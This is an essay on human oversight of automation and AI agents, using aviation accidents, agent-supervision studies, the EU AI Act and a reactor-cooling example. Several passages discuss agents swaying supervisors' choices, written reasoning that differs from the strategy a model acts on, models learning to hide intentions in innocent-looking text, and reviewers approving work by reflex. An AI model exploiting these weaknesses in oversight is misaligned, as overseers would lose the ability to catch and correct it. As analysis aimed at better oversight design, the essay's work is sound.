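The silent defects were definitely wrong, but many decisions in expert work have several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes these decisions while the agent does the legwork. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom*. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case it could for its option.

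The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

None of these choices was a mistake, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad option. Some may have found the argument convincing. But a supervisor is supposed to give a second opinion, and these analysts usually repeated the first one. An organisation that read only the analysts' explanations would find a human reason for every decision and very little sign of where those reasons came from.

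### Does written reasoning make an agent legible?

An agent often writes out its aims and the options it is considering, which an autopilot doesn't do. Bainbridge wanted something close to this for the operator who disagrees with a computer. If the agent writes that it is deleting a folder because nothing uses it, the supervisor can check whether anything does.

That works only if the writing reflects what is driving the agent's actions. Reid and colleagues treat it as well established that a model's written plan can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still consider written reasoning one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses it as a scratch pad and, for some tasks, can't reach the answer without writing certain things down. A suspicious passage is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a reassuring one is weaker evidence that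 there isn't one.

Models' reasoning may not stay this readable. They reason in human language largely because they learned from human writing, and Reid and colleagues warn that training them to be more effective agents could push them towards forms of reasoning that are more efficient but harder to read. Penalising a model for what it writes could also teach it to hide the same intentions in innocent-looking text. Both are arguments about what training might do, and the report includes no measurements of either effect.

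Even faithful reasoning helps only if someone reads it. In Wauters's game, the command players missed most often was a script with a familiar, harmless-sounding name. 65 percent of players approved it, even though the log just above the approval request showed that it sent data to an outside server.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and reasoning than its user can review, and the user is also trying to get a job done. Repeated approval requests wear down the user's attention. The user's skills also fade from lack of practice, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Developers may then train new models on this user's feedback, which would build the poor oversight into the next agent.

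This position paper has no experiment of its own, and some steps of its argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's trial measured something like the loss of attention within a single session. The loss of skill is more speculative for agents, because it would take months to develop and much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the idea that skill matters, but its participants with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing defects than the others. With only 36 participants, that result is weak evidence either way.

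Reid and colleagues make a related argument about groups of agents. They use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce work faster than people can review it. Tired reviewers then approve work by reflex, and eventually they no longer understand the task. Each added agent makes this worse. Decisions also become harder to reconstruct, because the reasoning is spread across several agents and no single log contains all of it. Reid and colleagues infer this from research on automation bias and fatigue and did not measure it in a working system. They recommend that organisations measure it by planting known errors among the approval requests, as Anthropic did with its testers.

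### Plans and warnings

People may scrutinise an agent more closely if it shows them a plan before it starts. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. A plan is short and describes an aim, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little. But Anthropic counted rejections, not errors found, and a user might reject a good plan after a change of mind, or approve one that the agent then doesn't follow. A better test would plant the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a series of commands for others, then count how many in each group caught it.

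*Looks Fine to Me* gives some evidence of how a visible failure affects the next check, though it tested no remedies. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task may be enough to undo the effect of a visible failure.

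## What can be done when the machine has to be faster than its supervisor?

Bainbridge conceded that an operator can't check every decision of a computer that works faster than people do. She expected the operator, at most, to judge at a "meta-level" whether the decisions look acceptable.

When a machine makes decisions too quickly for a person to check each one, the person can set goals and limits and watch for trends. Suppose a computer plans routes for 40 delivery vans and revises them every few seconds as traffic changes. The dispatcher can't check each revision, but can set a goal (every parcel delivered by six o'clock), set a limit (no driver works more than nine hours) and watch how many parcels are running late. If that number climbs on a quiet day, something is probably wrong.

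Bainbridge doubted that people could do even this. She argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for these decisions, the person supervising it has "an impossible task" in deciding which ones to accept.

Bainbridge's doubt seems too strong for the dispatcher, because it is often easier to recognise a bad answer than to find a good one. The dispatcher couldn't have worked out the routes, but can see that a van is overloaded. Nothing on the screen shows the best possible route, though, so the dispatcher can't see that every route is 10 percent longer than it needs to be. The doubt has more force when results arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn which of a computer's loans were mistakes. Until then, a loan officer reviewing them can rely only on the kind of judgement that the bank thought inadequate.

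Supervisors also have to choose what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what the AI marked badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These are participants' impressions, not counts of the errors they found, and some also liked checking whatever was easy and enjoyable to grade.

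Coarser supervision can turn into just waiting for alarms. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this "management by exception" and warns against it, because the supervisor misses the early signs that would have let them prevent the problem. The dispatcher therefore needs to see the number of late parcels rising, as well as a red light when it gets too high.

### Giving the person more time

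The simplest remedy is to slow the machine down. In the earlier example, with 12 decisions a minute and 15 seconds to check each, the designer would have to cut the rate to four a minute for the supervisor to check them all, reducing output by two thirds. A company might accept this for expense claims, but a yaw damper would be useless at that speed.

A hold point causes less delay, because the machine runs at full speed and waits for a person only before certain steps. If one of the 12 decisions each minute is irreversible, holding it takes 15 seconds of the supervisor's time and the other 11 go straight through. The designer has to identify the irreversible decisions correctly. Leveson recommends dividing critical actions into steps, as in the "arm, aim, fire" sequence for a weapon, so that the person can check the result of each step and abort if necessary. The person also has to know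 what releasing the hold will do. Otherwise the hold can fail, as the standby setting on the Patriot launchers did in 2003.

Batching lets a person review many decisions together. A company could hold its computer's payments until the end of the day, when a clerk looks through the list. Sorting the list by supplier or amount makes an odd payment easier to spot. This can delay a payment by up to a day, so batching works only for decisions that can wait. Random checks are much better at finding widespread errors than rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong, a clerk who checks 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with over 99 percent if 100 are wrong.

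With a veto window, as in Patriot's automatic mode, the machine goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. This makes sense when doing nothing would usually be worse than doing the wrong thing, as with an incoming missile. A longer window gives the supervisor more time for one hard decision, but it doesn't help when decisions keep arriving faster than the supervisor can check them. If the machine announces 12 actions every minute and the supervisor can check four, the other eight will eventually go through unchecked, whether each window lasts 30 seconds or an hour. A machine with a veto window therefore keeps acting when its supervisor is overloaded, whereas it would stop and wait at a hold point.

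### Limits and automatic monitors

A person can decide in advance what the machine may do, rather than check its decisions, and have a separate system block everything else. An online shop might let an agent refund up to £50 per order and £2,000 a day. The agent's wrong refunds then can't cost the shop more than £2,000 a day, however fast it works. The supervisor handles requests that exceed the limits, so the workload depends on how many there are, and customers asking for large refunds have to wait.

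Such limits prevent only the harms that somebody has thought of. An agent that refused every valid refund would stay within both limits. In discussing ways to catch operators' mistakes, Bainbridge thought it was usually better to check the effects of actions than the steps leading to them, because checking effects doesn't require assuming anything about the operator's strategy. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose methods nobody can follow.

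People can also set goals and limits wrongly. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who gave their navigation system a northern starting latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error until after take-off, and the crew had to turn back because they couldn't reset the system in flight.

An independent automatic monitor can check continuously for a particular danger, while a person is unlikely to keep watching a display that is nearly always right. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer can calculate the expected readings for display, it can also compare them with the actual readings and sound an alarm.

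The ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots that they may be about to fly into the ground, is a successful example. Wiener and Curry report that such accidents fell dramatically after Congress required the system in 1974, though they didn't separate its effect from other changes in aviation. Pilots often complained about its false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance.

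A monitor that only warns may have no effect. On one landing approach, the monitor gave three warnings, and company procedures required the crew to act. The captain carried on, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. A monitor able to take control might have prevented the accident, but each of its false alarms would have become a needless intervention.

Someone also has to notice when the monitor fails. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but each extra alarm can fail too, so people eventually have to rely on regular testing. Testing the human supervisor is more delicate. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among an agent's requests for approval, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Telling supervisors right after each test that the error was planted might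 avoid most of this distrust.

### Making failures obvious

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". People under strain tend to get gradually worse at a task, which engineers call graceful degradation and often count as a human strength. Bainbridge thought it was a bad quality in a computer because a gradual decline is hard to notice. Leveson accepts it as long as the supervisor can plainly see it happening. Leveson's approach seems better suited to an aircraft, where a complete autopilot failure is easy to notice but leaves the pilot with all the work at once.

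A watchdog timer is a simple way to reveal some failures. It sounds an alarm when a computer stops sending it a regular signal. Leveson notes that machines easily detect a missing signal, which people are very bad at noticing. A watchdog could have alerted operators to the frozen alarm screens at the nuclear plant, provided the failure also stopped the signal. But a computer can keep signalling while it makes bad decisions, so a watchdog can't replace the other checks.

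### When stopping is safe, and when it isn't

If stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge proposes that the machine shut itself down when something goes wrong. A packaging line can do this because the boxes can safely sit on the line. If the process can safely run for several more minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down.

People may avoid using a stop that disrupts too much work. Leveson describes a fully automated plant whose designers left out the usual walkways and warnings of moving robots because they expected people to enter so rarely that the whole plant could be switched off each time. The robots proved so unreliable that people had to go in several times a shift. Shutting everything down hurt production so badly that they got into the habit of entering with the robots running, and eventually someone was killed. If the staff had been able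 to stop just the robot they were fixing, they would have had much less reason to leave everything switched on.

Shutting down isn't an option for an aircraft in flight. Its wings need forward speed to produce lift, and even with the engines off, someone has to fly it. Switching off the autopilot only hands that work to the pilot. Bainbridge therefore counts aircraft among the processes that people or machines must stabilise instead of shutting down. During an approach, the closest thing to a stop button is the go-around, in which the aircraft climbs back to a height where the crew has more time, but this requires fuel, engine power and control of the aircraft.

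Some failures develop within seconds and give no warning, as in Bainbridge's example of a pressurised water reactor. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. That means giving up its benefits, but the other options all require more time than people would have.

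When a failure develops slightly more slowly, operators can gain time with drills they have practised until they hardly need to think. They need to practise often on a realistic simulator, and the drills have to cover every category of failure. If a drill requires more actions than a person can complete in time, automation has to do some of them.

Automatic responses can also cause accidents. Some propeller aircraft have a device that detects a loss of engine power after take-off and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Wiener and Curry describe a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles on which a broken hose in the device made it feather the right-hand propeller, although that engine hadn't lost power. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, the only one still driving the aircraft,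 and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific.

After the automatic response, the crew still had to secure the failed engine by hand. Leveson recommends that after an automatic action, the system should show the supervisor what it detected, what it did and how the equipment is now set. A message that the right propeller had feathered might have made the crew less likely to shut down the left engine.

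### Handing over control

Flight 006 showed how dangerous it can be when an autopilot suddenly releases a large correction. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, describes a proposal by Eric Geiselman and colleagues for safer handovers. They compare a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and blurting "Your Plane!" to the copilot. They studied two fatal crashes in 2009, a Colgan Air flight at Buffalo and an Air France flight off Brazil, and concluded that sudden disconnection was a design flaw that surprised pilots when they were already busy.

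US rules require a warning light and sound after an autopilot switches off. Geiselman and colleagues want the warning to come before the autopilot switches off, and the pilot to acknowledge taking control, as pilots do when they hand over to each other.

How early the warning should come depends on how long the pilot needs to take over. In the earlier example, the autopilot moved a control surface half a degree further every second and could move it 20 degrees in all. If the pilot needs 15 seconds, the warning has to come by 12.5 degrees. If the pull grew four times as fast, the surface would reach its limit in 10 seconds, so even a warning at the first movement would be too late.

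The autopilot could also release its correction gradually as the pilot takes over. But for a few seconds both would be flying the aircraft, and at Nagoya the crew and the autopilot worked against each other until the aircraft was almost impossible to control. Bainbridge stresses that a person has to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. A gradual transfer also requires an autopilot that still works. If its sensors have failed, keeping it engaged until the pilot responds may be worse than disconnecting it immediately.

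A handover also needs an explicit reply, because people can easily misread silence. Leveson describes an air traffic controller who had just started a shift when an aircraft didn't answer an instruction. The controller assumed it had already switched to the next sector's radio frequency. This seemed right because the previous controller hadn't mentioned the aircraft in the briefing and the next sector didn't call to ask where it was. In fact, nobody had been in contact with it for some time. An autopilot that treated a pilot's silence as agreement to take over could leave an aircraft with nobody flying it.

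### How easy should it be to switch off?

The case for an easy off switch is that designers can't foresee everything. Leveson warns that measures against human error mustn't keep people from intervening in an emergency when the designers' assumptions are wrong. At Nagoya, the rule that stopped force on the column from disconnecting the autopilot kept the pilots from intervening in such an emergency.

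Wiener and Curry raise the question of final authority in their account of a DC-9 that ran off the runway at Denver after its crew abandoned take-off because of a false stall warning. If a computer had decided whether to stop, they wrote, the decision would have been in the hands of "some distant software designer", and they left readers to judge whether that was comforting. The accident can support arguments for or against giving a computer that authority. A computer that relied on the false warning would also have stopped, but one that compared it with the normal airspeed and pitch might have continued the take-off, and the crew had only a split second to make that comparison.

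Guarding the switch makes most sense when people press it by accident, as the commander did at East Midlands. A cover or a second press would prevent many such slips without stopping anyone who wants control. If this took an extra half-second, an aircraft on a normal approach would descend about six feet in that time. Preventing a deliberate but mistaken disconnection is much harder, because the machine would have to overrule the pilot. Its designer would need to know in advance that the pilot would be wrong, but the crew at Nagoya were in a situation that the rule wasn't written for.

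How easy the switch should be to press also depends on what happens afterwards. Leveson recommends that one keystroke be enough to stop an unsafe action and put the system in a safe state. A packaging line can have a large, unguarded stop button because an accidental press only wastes some production. Disconnecting an autopilot doesn't put the aircraft in a safe state, so there is more reason to guard that button.

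### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

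Article 14 sets no maximum decision rate and doesn't generally require a person to check each decision, so supervision at a coarser level could satisfy it. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires a hold point, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

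Article 14 also requires the system to enable its overseers to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their computer aid could be wrong and often followed it anyway. Faas and colleagues cite an argument that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 mainly covers power and knowledge, but an overseer with a working stop button might still not press it because they are tired or bored.

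These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in education and the justice system, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management. The full high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write the equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments.

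Many AI agents may fall outside Article 14. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

### A worked choice: cooling a chemical reactor

Suppose a computer keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature by adjusting a coolant valve ten times a second. If cooling fails, the reaction runs out of control in four minutes and does £10 million of damage. Flooding the reactor with cold liquid stops the reaction, but takes a minute to work and ruins a £20,000 batch.

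At 15 seconds per check, 150 people would have to work continuously to check all 600 valve adjustments a minute. Slowing the computer to four adjustments a minute would let one person keep up, but the temperature might drift too far between adjustments. The operator should therefore set the temperature limits and watch both the trend and how far the valve is open. Changes to the recipe can wait for approval. If there are three an hour and each takes two minutes to check, they take six minutes of the operator's hour.

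A cooling failure leaves much less time. Suppose an independent sensor sounds an alarm as soon as cooling fails, and the operator takes 30 seconds to notice it, 90 to find the cause and 30 to start the flooding. The flooding takes another minute to work, so three and a half of the four minutes are gone. A small delay could be disastrous, so the flooding should start automatically 150 seconds after the alarm unless cooling has returned. Flooding costs so much less than a runaway reaction that it is worth doing whenever the chance of a runaway is above 0.2 percent.

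It is less obvious whether the operator should be able to cancel the countdown. If there are five false alarms a year and the operator cancels four, the plant saves £80,000 a year. But suppose cooling really fails once in 20 years, and the operator mistakenly cancels the countdown in one of every ten such failures. That mistake costs an average of £50,000 a year, reducing the saving to £30,000. If the operator makes the mistake in one of every five failures, the cancel button loses £20,000 a year. Real failures are too rare for anyone to measure which error rate is closer to the truth, and neither the saving nor the loss includes harm to anyone who might be near the reactor.

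It would be safer to cancel the countdown only on evidence that the cooling works. When the alarm sounds, the computer could open the valve further and check whether a second, separate sensor shows the temperature falling. A steady reading shouldn't be enough, because a stuck sensor would also give one. The operator should still have an unguarded button that starts the flooding immediately, since pressing it by mistake would ruin only one batch.
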